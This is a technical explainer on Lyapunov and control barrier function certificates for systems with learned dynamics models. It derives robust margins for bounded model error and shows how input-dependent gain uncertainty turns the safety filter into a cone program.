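# Lyapunov and Barrier Conditions That Allow for the Error of a Learned Dynamics Model

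## Stability and safety proofs, and the models they rely on

In control theory, a certificate is a function of a system's state, together with an inequality, that proves something about every future trajectory without computing them. A Lyapunov function proves stability, meaning that the state goes to a target and stays there. A barrier function proves safety, meaning that the state never leaves a set the designer has marked as acceptable. Lyapunov's theory is more than a century old (Dawson, Gao and Fan, 2022, *Safe Control with Learned Certificates*). Barrier functions are more recent, and Dai, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2023) list uses in legged robots crossing stepping stones, adaptive cruise control and groups of aircraft.

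Checking the inequality in either kind of proof requires equations for how the state changes. For many machines nobody has the exact equations, so engineers fit a model to data. The proof then holds for the fitted model but not necessarily for the machine. One remedy is to require the inequality to hold for every system within a stated distance of the model. This requires a credible estimate of how far the machine could be from the model, which can come from a Lipschitz bound, a Gaussian process, or errors that the designer assumes or measures.

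### Dynamics, learned model and residual

The state x is the list of numbers that describes a system at one moment, such as the angles and speeds of a robot arm's joints. The input u is whatever the controller can set, for instance the motor torques, and it has to come from an allowed set U. In continuous time the dynamics give the rate of change of the state:

ẋ = F(x, u)

In discrete time they give the state one step later, which the literature often writes with a plus sign:

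x⁺ = F(x, u)

A controller is a rule u = π(x) that assigns an input u to each state x. Substituting this rule into the dynamics gives the closed-loop system, which has no free input.

Much of the theory assumes that the input enters linearly, so that F(x, u) = F₀(x) + G(x)u. The drift F₀ describes what the system does when u is zero, and the control gain G multiplies the input.

The learned model F̂ is a function fitted to data that predicts how the state changes, given the state and the input. The residual is what it gets wrong:

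e(x, u) = F(x, u) − F̂(x, u)

In *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates*, Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2026) write the true dynamics as a known model plus an unknown error. (CBF and CLF stand for control barrier function and control Lyapunov function.) Dai and colleagues split the error further, into a part in the drift and a part in the control gain. If the gain is wrong, the size of the error depends on the control input.

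### Lyapunov functions

Fix a controller and let the target be x = 0. A function V is a Lyapunov function if V(0) = 0, if V(x) > 0 everywhere else, and if V decreases along trajectories:

V̇(x) = ∇V(x) · F(x, π(x)) < 0 for every x ≠ 0

∇V is the gradient of V, the vector that points in the direction in which V rises fastest. The formula follows from the chain rule, and it shows that the rate of change of V at a state depends only on that state and the velocity there. This makes the method practical, because a claim about all future time can be proved by checking an inequality at each state.

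This inequality gives convergence because V falls whenever the state is away from the target. A trajectory that starts in a bounded region of the form V ≤ c therefore cannot leave it. V also cannot fall below zero, so it must level off, and under the inequality it can do so only at the target. Dawson and colleagues suggest thinking of V as a generalized energy that the system dissipates until it comes to rest.

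Designers often ask for a definite rate, V̇ ≤ −cV with c > 0. Integrating this gives V(x(t)) ≤ e^(−ct) V(x(0)). If V also lies between k₁‖x‖² and k₂‖x‖² for two positive constants, the distance to the target obeys

‖x(t)‖ ≤ √(k₂/k₁) · e^(−ct/2) · ‖x(0)‖

This property is called exponential stability. The discrete-time counterpart is V(x⁺) ≤ (1 − α)V(x) with 0 < α ≤ 1, so V shrinks by at least a fixed fraction at each step.

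### Barrier functions

For safety the designer picks a function h that is non-negative on the safe set and negative outside it, so that the safe set is C = {x : h(x) ≥ 0}. The certificate inequality is

ḣ(x) = ∇h(x) · F(x, π(x)) ≥ −γh(x), with γ > 0

Under this inequality h can shrink no faster than exponentially, so h(x(t)) ≥ e^(−γt) h(x(0)), and a value that starts non-negative stays non-negative. On the edge of the set, where h = 0, the inequality reads ḣ ≥ 0, which means that the state may slide along the edge or turn back but may not cross it. A set that no trajectory leaves once it is inside is forward invariant, and forward invariance of C is what safety means from here on. (Some authors flip the sign. In the survey by Dawson and colleagues the safe set is h ≤ 0, which makes barrier and Lyapunov functions look more alike.)

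The inequality allows h to decrease, but limits how fast, and the limit tightens as the state nears the boundary. A smaller γ makes the limit stricter, so the system must start slowing down farther from the boundary.

In discrete time the condition becomes

h(x⁺) ≥ (1 − γ)h(x), with 0 < γ ≤ 1

as in *Safe Polytope-in-Polytope Motion Planning and Control with Control Barrier Functions* (2026). Applying it k times gives h(x_k) ≥ (1 − γ)^k h(x₀), which is again non-negative if h(x₀) is. At γ = 1 it asks only that the next state be safe. Checking the edge of the set is not enough here, because a discrete step can carry the state from well inside the set to well outside it without ever landing on the edge. The inequality has to hold at interior states too.

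*Safe Policy Synthesis in Multi-Agent POMDPs via Discrete-Time Barrier Functions* (2019) allows a somewhat more general rate of decrease than a fixed γ and gives two further results for the discrete version. A set is invariant if and only if a barrier function exists for it, so in principle the method can certify any invariant set. If the inequality also holds on a region around the safe set, states that start in that region converge to the safe set.

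### Choosing an input that satisfies the inequality

So far the controller has been given, but designers more often start with V or h and need to find a controller that satisfies the corresponding inequality. V is a control Lyapunov function if at every state some allowed input satisfies the Lyapunov inequality. A control barrier function h is defined the same way, using the barrier inequality. A state is feasible if such an input exists there.

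When the input enters linearly, the barrier inequality is linear in u:

∇h(x) · F₀(x) + ∇h(x) · G(x)u ≥ −γh(x)

At each state it cuts the space of inputs in two with a flat boundary, and every input on one side will do. This suggests a simple way to make an existing controller safe. Let u_des be the input that it would like to apply, chosen for speed or comfort or by a neural network, with no thought of safety. Then apply the input that solves

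minimize ‖u − u_des‖² over u in U, subject to the barrier inequality

If the limits on u are also linear, this is a quadratic program, an optimization with a quadratic objective and linear constraints. Modern solvers are fast enough to solve one at every control step. If u_des already satisfies the inequality, the program returns it unchanged. Otherwise it returns the nearest input that does, which is why engineers call this a safety filter.

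With a single inequality and no limits on u the answer has a closed form. Write the inequality as p · u ≥ q, where p = G(x)ᵀ∇h(x) and q = −γh(x) − ∇h(x) · F₀(x). When u_des falls short, the filter applies

u = u_des + p(q − p · u_des)/‖p‖²

which satisfies the inequality with equality. It pushes in the direction that raises h most effectively, and only as far as it must. If p = 0 the input has no influence on h at that state, and then the state is feasible only if q ≤ 0. Limits on u can make a state infeasible even when p is not zero, because the push that the formula asks for may be larger than the actuators can deliver.

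The same program works with a Lyapunov inequality instead of a barrier inequality. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (Ames, Xu and colleagues, 2016) combines both in one program. The two can conflict, for example when an obstacle lies between the state and its target. In Dawson and colleagues' version, safety is a hard constraint, while the program can violate the stability constraint with a penalty in the objective. The system can then stop making progress for a while to stay safe, or get stuck permanently if no safe direction leads closer to the target.

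An input defined by an optimization might jump as the state moves, in which case the closed-loop equation may not have a well-defined solution. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) gives conditions under which the resulting controller is Lipschitz continuous, meaning that the change in the input is at most a fixed multiple of the change in the state, which rules out jumps.

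### A certificate that is true of the model and false of the system

The dynamics enter each certificate in one place only, the product of a gradient with F. Replacing F by the learned model plus the residual gives

ḣ(x) = ∇h(x) · F̂(x, u) + ∇h(x) · e(x, u)

and likewise for V. The designer can compute the first term. A proof on the learned model amounts to setting the second term to zero.

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues give a scalar example in which an input satisfies the barrier inequality on the model but makes the true system unsafe. The model is ẋ = u, the true system is ẋ = −(1 + x)u, and h(x) = x, so the safe set is x ≥ 0. The input u = 1 gives ḣ = 1 on the model, which satisfies the inequality at every safe state. At x = 0, however, the true state moves with velocity −1 and immediately leaves the safe set.

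That model has the sign of the control gain wrong, but a decent model can also be unsafe. Suppose the model is still ẋ = u, the true system is ẋ = u − 0.1, and the desired input is always −1. The filter applies u = −γx once x is small, so on the model the state approaches zero and never crosses it. The true state obeys ẋ = −γx − 0.1, so it crosses zero and settles at −0.1/γ. This happens partly because the filter alters the desired input as little as possible. Whenever it intervenes, it leaves no slack in the inequality, so any residual in the harmful direction, however small, violates it.

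The safety violation in this case is limited because the slightly larger set x ≥ −0.1/γ is still invariant. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* gives general conditions under which a relaxed set of this kind stays invariant under a disturbance. When model error invalidates a Lyapunov certificate, the state can grow without bound. For example, the model ẋ = u with controller u = −x and V = x² gives V̇ = −2x². If the true dynamics are ẋ = u + 2x, the closed loop is ẋ = x, and the state diverges from any nonzero starting point.

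### The example system

One small system is enough to compare the different ways of bounding the residual. Teutsch, Molodchyk and colleagues (2026), in *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise*, use it as a benchmark for safe control and took it from Lahr, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal kernel regression bounds under energy-bounded noise*. State and input are single numbers:

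x⁺ = 0.5x + u − 1 + f(x), with |u| ≤ 2.05

The controller knows the part 0.5x + u − 1. It does not know f, which is really

f(x) = exp(−x²) sin(10x)

a wave that oscillates quickly near x = 0 and has nearly died out by |x| = 2. The controller has to learn f from noisy measurements of its value at sampled states. At every step the next state must satisfy

x⁺ ≥ 0.05x

This is the discrete-time barrier condition with h(x) = x and γ = 0.95, so the safe set is x ≥ 0. From a safe state, the next state must also be safe and at least one twentieth as far from the edge. Teutsch and colleagues test the states with |x| < 2, half of which lie outside the safe set. From a negative state, the condition requires the system to move at least 95% of the way to zero in one step.

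Solving the requirement for the input gives

u ≥ 1 − 0.45x − f(x)

and a state is feasible if the right-hand side is at most 2.05. For a controller that knew f exactly, every test state would be feasible, though in one place only barely. Near x = −0.16 the wave is at its lowest and the requirement is about u ≥ 2.046, which leaves 0.004 to spare. (With a limit of 2 on the input, that state would be infeasible even with perfect knowledge.) Inside the safe set the tightest spot is near x = 0.46, where about 0.45 is to spare.

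Among the inputs that satisfy the requirement, the controller picks the one with the lowest cost (x⁺)² + u², instead of staying near a desired input. At x = 0, where f(0) = 0, the lowest-cost input without the safety requirement would be u = 0.5. Its cost would be 0.5, but it would send the state to −0.5, outside the safe set. The requirement raises both the input and the cost to 1. Across the test range, except in a short interval around x = 0.16, the lowest-cost safe input meets the requirement with equality, so the controller has no slack almost everywhere, like the filter above.

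If the controller ignored f and used only the known part of the dynamics, then at x = 0.47 it would apply u = 0.7885 and predict a next state of 0.0235, the smallest value the condition permits. But f(0.47) is about −0.80, so the true next state would be about −0.78.

A learning controller does better by using its measurements to form an estimate μ(x) of f(x), which gives the learned model 0.5x + u − 1 + μ(x). Teutsch and colleagues call f the residual dynamics, but in the terms used above the residual is f(x) − μ(x), the error that remains after learning. This residual does not depend on u because the model uses the true control gain, which is 1.

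## Requiring the inequality for every system in the uncertainty set

A designer with an error bound knows how far the true dynamics can be from the learned model, but not in which direction. All the dynamics within that distance form the uncertainty set. In the simplest case the bound is a single number r and the set is a ball around the model, which contains every F with

‖F(x, u) − F̂(x, u)‖ ≤ r at every state x and input u

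The true system is one of these, and nobody knows which. The designer therefore requires the certificate inequality for all of them.

### One input for all members

For a barrier function the robust condition is:

for every state x, there is an input u in U such that, for every F in the uncertainty set, ∇h(x) · F(x, u) ≥ −γh(x)

At each state, a single input must satisfy the inequality for every F in the uncertainty set, because the controller measures the state and chooses an input without knowing F. Requiring only that each F have some input that satisfies the inequality would be weaker. For example, suppose the set has two members, ẋ = 2u − 1 and ẋ = −2u − 1, and h(x) = x. At x = 0 the velocity must not be negative, so the first system needs u ≥ 0.5 and the second needs u ≤ −0.5. Each system has safe inputs, but no input is safe for both, so a controller that does not know which system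 it is driving cannot guarantee safety.

*Robust Dynamic Safety Margins are Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Freire, Jafarpour and Nicotra, 2026) states the condition in the strong order, where one input must work for every disturbance. Other papers are looser. *Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions* (Kolathaya and Ames, 2018) defines a robust barrier function with "for all disturbances" before the choice of input, which would let the input depend on the disturbance and cancel it. The paper's example controller uses only the state, so the wording causes no problem there.

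Freire and colleagues consider an external disturbance that can change over time. A residual fits their framework because, along any trajectory, it is one such disturbance signal. They also prove a partial converse. If some continuous controller keeps the velocity from pointing out of a closed and bounded safe set under every allowed disturbance, then any smooth h that describes the set satisfies the robust condition, provided that a suitable increasing function of h may replace γh. So for such sets the condition is no stricter than robust safety. If it rules out too much, the cause is the uncertainty set, the choice of γ, or the choice of safe set.

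### The margin

A ball has infinitely many members, but one calculation covers them all. Write F = F̂ + e. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the dot product of two vectors is at most the product of their lengths, so

∇h · F = ∇h · F̂ + ∇h · e ≥ ∇h · F̂ − ‖∇h‖r

The two sides are equal when e has length r and points straight against ∇h, and the ball contains a system with that residual. Hence an input works for every member exactly when

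∇h(x) · F̂(x, u) ≥ −γh(x) + ‖∇h(x)‖r

The last term is the margin. For a Lyapunov function with decay rate c the same steps give

∇V(x) · F̂(x, u) ≤ −cV(x) − ‖∇V(x)‖r

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues take these two inequalities as their definitions of robust barrier and Lyapunov functions.

The margin does not contain u, so if the model is linear in the input, the constraint is still linear and the safety filter is still a quadratic program. In the filter's closed form, q grows by ‖∇h‖r, so whenever the filter intervenes, it pushes the input further by ‖∇h‖r/‖p‖. Where p = 0, the model's drift must satisfy the inequality by at least the full margin. *Learned Lyapunov Shielding for Adaptive Control* (2026), which applies the Lyapunov version to a neural-network model, imposes this as a separate condition on the drift.

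The margin prevents the failure in the earlier example, where the model was ẋ = u, the true system was ẋ = u − 0.1, and the filter let the state fall below zero. With r = 0.1, the filter applies u = −γx + 0.1 near the edge, so the true state obeys ẋ = −γx and never crosses zero. If the model were exact, the same filter would stop the state at x = 0.1/γ, and the system could never use the states between 0 and 0.1/γ.

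When the uncertainty set is a ball, the order of the phrases does not affect which states are feasible, because the worst residual is the same for every input. The order still affects which input is safe to apply. When the worst residual depends on the input, as in the two-member example, the order also affects which states are feasible.

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues point out that the proof uses the bound only at the states and inputs that the system actually visits, so the bound does not have to hold everywhere. This requirement is much weaker, but the visited states depend on the controller, which depends on r. Similarly, a bound that holds only on some region proves nothing about a trajectory that leaves that region, and *Learned Lyapunov Shielding for Adaptive Control* warns that strong disturbances can push a trajectory out.

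In discrete time the state jumps, so the gradient at the current state is no longer the right quantity. What matters is how much h can differ between the predicted next state and the true one. If h has Lipschitz constant L_h, the difference is at most L_h r, and the robust condition becomes

h(F̂(x, u)) − L_h r ≥ (1 − γ)h(x)

The constant L_h has to be valid on a region that contains every predicted next state and everything within r of it. Unlike the continuous-time margin, L_h r can be larger than necessary, because L_h is the steepest slope of h anywhere in the region and h may be flatter near the prediction. The exact requirement would use the smallest value of h within distance r of the predicted state. *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (2026) works directly with the difference h(F̂) − h(F), which it calls the signed barrier shortfall.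 Only positive values are harmful, since a negative value means the true next state is safer than the predicted one.

In the example system h(x) = x, so L_h = 1 and the margin is exact. If the learned estimate μ(x) is within r of f(x), the requirement on the input is

u ≥ 1 − 0.45x − μ(x) + r

Requiring the inequality for every system in the uncertainty set is never looser than requiring it under perfect knowledge, and it is stricter by at most 2r (when the estimate is r too low). Under perfect knowledge, the smallest margin in the safe set was about 0.45, so every safe state remains feasible as long as r is below about 0.22. Near x = −0.16, outside the safe set, the margin was only 0.004. Even if the estimate there is exactly right, the state is infeasible unless the designer can prove that the estimate is accurate to within 0.004.

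### The tolerated error

The calculation can also run the other way, from a certificate to the largest r it can withstand. Fix a controller and write f̂(x) = F̂(x, π(x)) for the closed-loop model. V decreases under every residual shorter than

ρ(x) = −∇V(x) · f̂(x) / ‖∇V(x)‖

This is the tolerated error at x. A residual of this length in the direction of ∇V would hold V constant. The tolerated error equals the component of the model's velocity along −∇V, so it depends on how fast the model's trajectories cross the level sets of V. For a barrier function h, the tolerated error is (∇h · f̂ + γh)/‖∇h‖.

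Multiplying V by a positive constant scales the margin ‖∇V‖r and the decrease on the model by the same factor, so ρ does not change. Scaling V down to make it flatter therefore reduces the margin, but not relative to the decrease. Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, prove that any positive multiple of a robust Lyapunov function is also a robust Lyapunov function. They use this to justify training a network with a preset cap on its Lipschitz constant.

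The tolerated error depends on the shape of V. For example, V = x₁² + x₂² and V = x₁² + 100x₂² both prove that the model ẋ = −x in the plane is stable. At the state (1, 0.1), the first tolerates an error of about 1.0, the full speed of the model. The second tolerates only about 0.2, because its level sets are long thin ellipses and the model crosses them at a shallow angle.

### Why a constant bound fails near the target

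Take ẋ = −x on the line, with V = x²/2. Adding a residual e gives

V̇ = −x² + xe

and the tolerated error is |x|. If all that the designer knows is |e| ≤ r, then V̇ is certain to be negative only where |x| > r. A trajectory that starts outside this range satisfies

|x(t)| ≤ r + e^(−t)(|x(0)| − r)

so it converges to the interval |x| ≤ r. No cleverer proof could do better, because the set contains the system ẋ = −x + r, which comes to rest at x = r.

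Suppose instead that the bound is proportional to the distance to the target, |e| ≤ a|x| with a < 1. Then V̇ ≤ −(1 − a)x², which gives |x(t)| ≤ e^(−(1−a)t)|x(0)|. The system is still exponentially stable, but the guaranteed convergence is slower. At a = 1 the residual e = x would stop the motion, and for a > 1 the state can diverge, as in the earlier example with residual 2x.

The same thing happens for every model and every V. The tolerated error is one component of the model's velocity, so it cannot exceed ‖f̂(x)‖, which goes to zero at the target if the controller is continuous and the model comes to rest there. Any constant r > 0 is therefore too large in some neighbourhood of the target. A discontinuous controller can avoid this in some cases. For the model ẋ = u, the input u = −x − r sign(x) cancels the worst residual right up to the target. *Robust Safety-Critical Control for Dynamic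 Robotics* (Nguyen and Sreenath, 2020) describes this approach, called sliding mode control, and its main drawback, chattering, in which the input switches back and forth rapidly.

Some published conditions cannot be satisfied at the target. The continuous-time stability theorem of Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues assumes a continuous controller that satisfies the robust Lyapunov inequality with a constant r on a region that includes the target. No such controller exists for r > 0, because the model's velocity would have to point inward at a speed of at least r from every side, which a continuous controller cannot produce. Their discrete-time condition is V(F̂(x, u)) + L_V r ≤ (1 − c)V(x), where L_V is the Lipschitz constant of V. If r > 0, the left-hand side is positive at the target and the right-hand side is zero. As written, both theorems therefore apply only when r = 0. For positive r,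 the designer has to exclude a neighbourhood of the target and accept a weaker conclusion.

Wei and colleagues explicitly require V to decrease only outside a ball of some radius m around the target. This gives ultimate boundedness, meaning that after a finite time the state stays within a fixed distance of the target. That distance can be larger than m because the state can leave the ball again, though it cannot leave the smallest level set of V that contains the ball. If V lies between k₁‖x‖² and k₂‖x‖², that level set extends at most √(k₂/k₁) · m from the target. Elongated level sets therefore reduce both the error that can be tolerated and the final accuracy.

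For many machines a small final error is good enough. To prove convergence to the target itself there are two repairs, and the first is an error bound that vanishes there. Wei and colleagues show how to get one from Lipschitz constants. Suppose that the residual is zero at the target, that it changes by at most K_x per unit of state and K_u per unit of input, and that the controller's own Lipschitz constant is K_π. Then

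‖e(x, π(x))‖ ≤ (K_x + K_u K_π)‖x‖

The bound must also stay below the tolerated error, just as *a* had to be below 1. The first assumption, that the true system rests exactly where the model does, is a strong one. Physics sometimes guarantees this (a pendulum hanging straight down stays there without torque), but a robot arm holding an unknown load will not balance at the torque the model predicts.

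The second repair is a separate proof for a small region around the target. Suppose that |e| ≤ 0.2 everywhere in the example above, and that the designer also knows |e| ≤ 0.5|x| for |x| ≤ 0.5. The constant bound proves that the state comes within 0.5 of the target in finite time, and the proportional bound proves that it converges from there. The designer needs the finer bound only on a small region, where it is easier to collect data or to use a linear approximation of the dynamics. The set that the first proof shows the state will reach must lie inside the region where the second proof works. The local proof also needs the true system to rest at the target, so it does not help with the unknown load.

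### Barrier functions without the margin

Barrier functions do not have this difficulty, because the model can move inward at the edge of a safe set, and a constant r is tolerable as long as the inward speed exceeds it. The choice with barriers is whether to include the margin at all.

Suppose that the controller satisfies the ordinary inequality on the model, with no margin, and let M be the maximum of ‖∇h‖. On the true system

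ḣ ≥ −γh − rM = −γ(h + rM/γ)

This is the ordinary barrier inequality for the function h + rM/γ. The true system therefore keeps the larger set

h(x) ≥ −rM/γ

invariant, and a state that starts in the safe set can leave it by no more than this. In the example with the residual of −0.1, r = 0.1 and M = 1, which gives the limit of −0.1/γ found there. Kolathaya and Ames call the general property input-to-state safety: a slightly larger set is invariant, and it shrinks back to the safe set as the disturbance goes to zero.

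A larger γ makes the violation smaller because it pulls the state back harder once the state is outside the safe set. But it also delays braking, and the input limits may not allow braking that late.

The argument needs both the inequality on the model and the error bound to hold throughout the larger set, outside the states the designer meant to visit. Kolathaya and Ames give an example where this goes wrong. The system is ẋ = −x + x²u, the safe set is x ≤ 2, and the controller u = 0 is safe. Now let a disturbance of 1 add to the input. At x = 2 the velocity is −2 + 4 = 2, and the state runs off without limit, because the effect of the disturbance grows as x² and no constant r covers it. They repair this with the controller u = −x². With h = 2 − x and a disturbance d this gives

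ḣ = x + x⁴ − x²d ≥ x − d²/4

since x⁴ − x²d + d²/4 is a square. The guarantee is then x ≤ 2 + d²/4, or 2.25 for a disturbance of 1.

The same trick works whenever the error enters through the input, so that the residual is G(x)d with ‖d‖ ≤ δ. The designer adds ‖Gᵀ∇h‖²/ε to the right-hand side of the inequality on the model, for a chosen ε > 0. Completing the square gives ḣ ≥ −γh − εδ²/4, so the system keeps h ≥ −εδ²/(4γ). The designer does not need to know δ to build the controller, which is useful when there is no trustworthy error bound, but without a bound the size of the possible violation is also unknown. A smaller ε reduces the violation but makes the controller more conservative. *Safe Controller Synthesis with Tunable Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2021) lets ε vary with h, so that the extra term can be large near the edge of the safe set and small deep inside it.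 *Control Barrier Functions and Input-to-State Safety with Application to Automated Vehicles* (2022) calculates the resulting guaranteed lower bound on h.

Freire and colleagues see two philosophies here. Input-to-state safety is generally less conservative, but it tolerates small violations, which may be unacceptable in a safety-critical system. The difference is smaller than it looks, because the designer can apply the ordinary condition to a safe set that is smaller by just the right amount. Using h − rM/γ as the barrier function, with no margin, gives

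∇h · F̂ ≥ −γh + rM

which is the robust condition with ‖∇h‖ replaced by its maximum. A buffer around the obstacle and a margin in the inequality are then the same thing, except that the margin adapts to the gradient at each state and the buffer does not. If h is the distance to a flat wall, ‖∇h‖ is 1 everywhere and the two coincide.

### Sets of other shapes

A ball puts the same bound on the error in every direction, but designers often know more about the error than that. In a mechanical system, for example, the rate of change of position is the velocity by definition, so only the accelerations can be wrong. Wei and colleagues use this kind of knowledge by writing the residual as Ed, where the known matrix E picks out the affected directions and ‖d‖ is at most r(x), a bound that can vary with the state. The margin becomes ‖Eᵀ∇V‖r(x), which for a mechanical system excludes the part of the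 gradient along the positions.

For any set, the margin is the largest value of −∇h · e over the residuals e in the set. If each component has its own bound, |e_i| ≤ r_i, the set is a box and the margin is the sum of r_i|∂h/∂x_i|. For a general polytope (a region with flat faces), Freire and colleagues compute the margin with a linear program. As long as the set does not depend on the input, the controller can compute the margin first and then solve the usual quadratic program.

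Many engineers know the form of the equations but not the numbers in them. Cohen, Belta and Tron (2022), in *Robust Control Barrier Functions for Nonlinear Control Systems with Uncertainty*, argue that this is the practical case for robots, whose inertia, friction and damping are uncertain while the structure of the dynamics is well known. They write the dynamics as

ẋ = F̂(x, u) + Φ(x, u)θ

where Φ is a known matrix of terms and θ is a list of unknown parameters, each between known limits. Some of the terms contain u, so the worst θ can change with the input. The worst case always lies at a corner of the parameter box, and the controller could impose the inequality at every corner, but a box in n dimensions has 2ⁿ of them. For ten parameters that means 1,024 constraints.

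Cohen and colleagues use linear-programming duality to avoid checking every corner of the box. The robust condition contains a minimum over θ, which is awkward inside an optimization because it must be solved separately for every candidate u. Duality replaces it with a maximum over auxiliary variables that has the same value. If any choice of these variables satisfies the constraint, the constraint also holds for the worst-case θ. The program can therefore search for u and the auxiliary variables together, and it remains a quadratic program. Its size grows with the number of faces of the box, which is 20 for ten parameters. Because the minimum and maximum are equal, the method is no more conservative than checking every corner. While the system runs, an algorithm also rules out parameter values that do not fit the measured data, which shrinks the box and makes the controller less conservative.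 The guarantee holds throughout, provided that the true parameters were in the box at the start.

Another common shape describes an actuator that does not deliver quite what the controller commands. Buch, Liao and Seiler (2021), in *Robust Control Barrier Functions with Sector-Bounded Uncertainties*, assume that the delivered input lies in a sector, which for a single input means between s₁u and s₂u, with s₁ at most 1 and s₂ at least 1. After rescaling the control gain by the average of the two slopes, the error in the input is a vector w with

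‖w‖ ≤ σ‖u‖, where σ = (s₂ − s₁)/(s₂ + s₁)

An actuator that delivers between 80% and 120% of the command has σ = 0.2. The margin is σ‖Gᵀ∇h‖‖u‖, with the rescaled gain in place of G. It is zero when the input is zero and grows with the input's size. The constraint is then no longer linear in u, so the filter must solve a second-order cone program, a somewhat harder kind of convex optimization.

### When the data leave only one model

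Knowing the form of the equations can, in the extreme, remove the uncertainty altogether. Wooding, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *k-Inductive Neural Barrier Certificates for Unknown Nonlinear Dynamics*, consider discrete-time systems without an input, of the form

x⁺ = A D(x)

where D(x) is a known list of functions of the state and A is an unknown matrix of coefficients. They record one trajectory, put the values of D at the visited states into the columns of a matrix D₀, and put the states one step later into the columns of X₁. Then X₁ = A D₀. If the rows of D₀ are linearly independent, there is a matrix Q with D₀Q = I, and so A = X₁Q. The uncertainty set has shrunk to a single system, and the certificate needs no margin. In their main example the system has two state variables and the list has six terms, among them exp(−x₁) and sin²(x₁), and a trajectory of seven samples is enough.

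They use this exact model to certify safety with a relaxed kind of barrier function. Their function B has the opposite sign to h. It is at most zero on the initial states and greater than (k − 1)η on the unsafe states, for some whole number k and some η ≥ 0. B may rise by up to η in one step, but after k steps it must be no higher than where it started. If a trajectory starts with B ≤ 0, then B ≤ 0 again every k steps, and in between B can reach at most (k − 1)η, which is too low for the unsafe states. With k = 1 this is a conventional barrier certificate. The main example uses k = 2 and η = 0.1, with a small neural network trained to represent B. After one round of retraining, a solver that searches the whole state region finds no violations. The same function fails the conventional test.

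To get a single model from the data, Wooding and colleagues explicitly assume that the measurements contain no noise and that the list contains every term in the true dynamics, though it may also contain superfluous ones. These are strong assumptions, and neither is easy to confirm from so little data. Six linearly independent samples would fit the six terms perfectly even if the list were missing a term, and the seventh sample adds only one equation per state variable to check the fit. The samples are 0.1 seconds apart, so the visited states are close together and the equations for A are probably close to dependent. Small measurement errors would then cause large errors in the coefficients, even though there are few unknowns.

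Wooding and colleagues cite earlier work that extends such methods to noisy data, and other work that allows missing terms if their size has a known bound. In both cases the data no longer determine a single system, so the certificate needs a margin again.

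## When the effect of the control is itself uncertain

If the model error lies in a ball of fixed radius r, the required margin, ‖∇h‖r, does not depend on the input. But the input multiplies any error in the control gain, so a larger input makes the result less certain. At some states, no input of any size can be proven safe.

### A margin that grows with the input

Write the learned model as F̂(x, u) = F̂₀(x) + Ĝ(x)u, and suppose that the designer has a separate error bound for each part:

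‖F₀(x) − F̂₀(x)‖ ≤ e_f(x) and ‖G(x) − Ĝ(x)‖ ≤ e_g(x)

The norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector, so the residual is at most e_f + e_g‖u‖ long. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives the robust barrier condition

∇h · F̂₀ + ∇h · Ĝu ≥ −γh + ‖∇h‖(e_f + e_g‖u‖)

As with the ball, the condition is exact, because for any input u the uncertainty set contains a system in which the drift error and the gain error's contribution both point directly opposite ∇h and are as large as the set allows. For a Lyapunov function, the margin is the same, with ∇V in place of ∇h.

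Three abbreviations make the condition easier to study:

p = Ĝᵀ∇h, s = ‖∇h‖e_g, q = −γh − ∇h · F̂₀ + ‖∇h‖e_f

The condition becomes

p · u − s‖u‖ ≥ q

Here q is what the input must contribute to ḣ after accounting for the drift and its margin. According to the model, the input contributes p · u, but the gain error can reduce this by up to s‖u‖.

### From a quadratic program to a cone program

With more than one input, the term s‖u‖ makes the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable inputs curved, so the safety filter is no longer a quadratic program. Rearranged, the condition reads

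s‖u‖ ≤ p · u − q

An inequality of this form, with the length of a linear expression on the left and a linear expression on the right, is a second-order cone constraint. The filter's objective fits the same form: add a variable t, require ‖u − u_des‖ ≤ t, and minimize t. The result is a second-order cone program. (With a single input the program stays quadratic, because s|u| is the larger of su and −su, and the condition splits into the linear inequalities (p − s)u ≥ q and (p + s)u ≥ q.)

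Long, Dhiman and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Control Synthesis with Uncertain Dynamics and Constraints*, derive a cone program of this kind with a single bound e_F on the combined error in drift and gain, which makes the margin ‖∇h‖e_F√(1 + ‖u‖²). They also allow for errors in h and its gradient, because their simulated wheeled robot has to estimate the distance to obstacles from a laser scanner. They ran the robot ten times in each of ten environments. A filter that ignored all errors completed 82% of the runs without a collision at the lowest of three levels of scanner noise, and only 37% at the highest. The robust filter completed every run without a collision. At the middle noise level, in the five environments where both filters always succeeded, the robust filter's path was 6% to 45% further from the reference path than the other filter's. Solving the cone program took 12.2 milliseconds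 on average, against 8.6 for the quadratic program.

These results are stronger evidence for allowing for errors in h than for allowing for errors in the gain, because the learned dynamics were accurate and the scanner noise varied between runs. Long and colleagues also note that large error bounds can leave the cone program without a solution.

### When a safe input exists

The shortened condition shows exactly when that happens. Consider all inputs of a given length ℓ. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality p · u is at most ‖p‖ℓ, and it reaches this value when u points along p. The largest possible left-hand side is therefore

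(‖p‖ − s)ℓ

If ‖p‖ > s, this grows without limit as ℓ increases, so a large enough input satisfies the condition for any q. When q is positive, the smallest such input points along p and has length q/(‖p‖ − s).

If ‖p‖ ≤ s, the maximum of the expression is 0, reached at ℓ = 0. No input does better than zero input, so the state is feasible only if zero input satisfies the condition, that is, only if q ≤ 0.

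The test thus compares the learned gain along ∇h with ‖∇h‖e_g. When the test fails, the uncertainty set contains a system on which the input has no effect on h. (Its gain differs from Ĝ by −∇h pᵀ/‖∇h‖², a matrix of norm ‖p‖/‖∇h‖, which is at most e_g.) If q is positive, that system with the worst drift violates the inequality under every input, so even a controller that knew the system exactly could not satisfy it. In the earlier example with ẋ = 2u − 1 and ẋ = −2u − 1, each system had safe inputs of its own. A bound on the gain error that admits both systems also admits every system between them, including ẋ = −1, which no input can keep safe.

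The actuator from earlier, which delivers between 80% and 120% of the command, fails the test only when p = 0, because s is always a fifth of ‖p‖. A bound on the relative error of the gain is much more useful here than an absolute bound of similar size, because it guarantees the sign of the gain.

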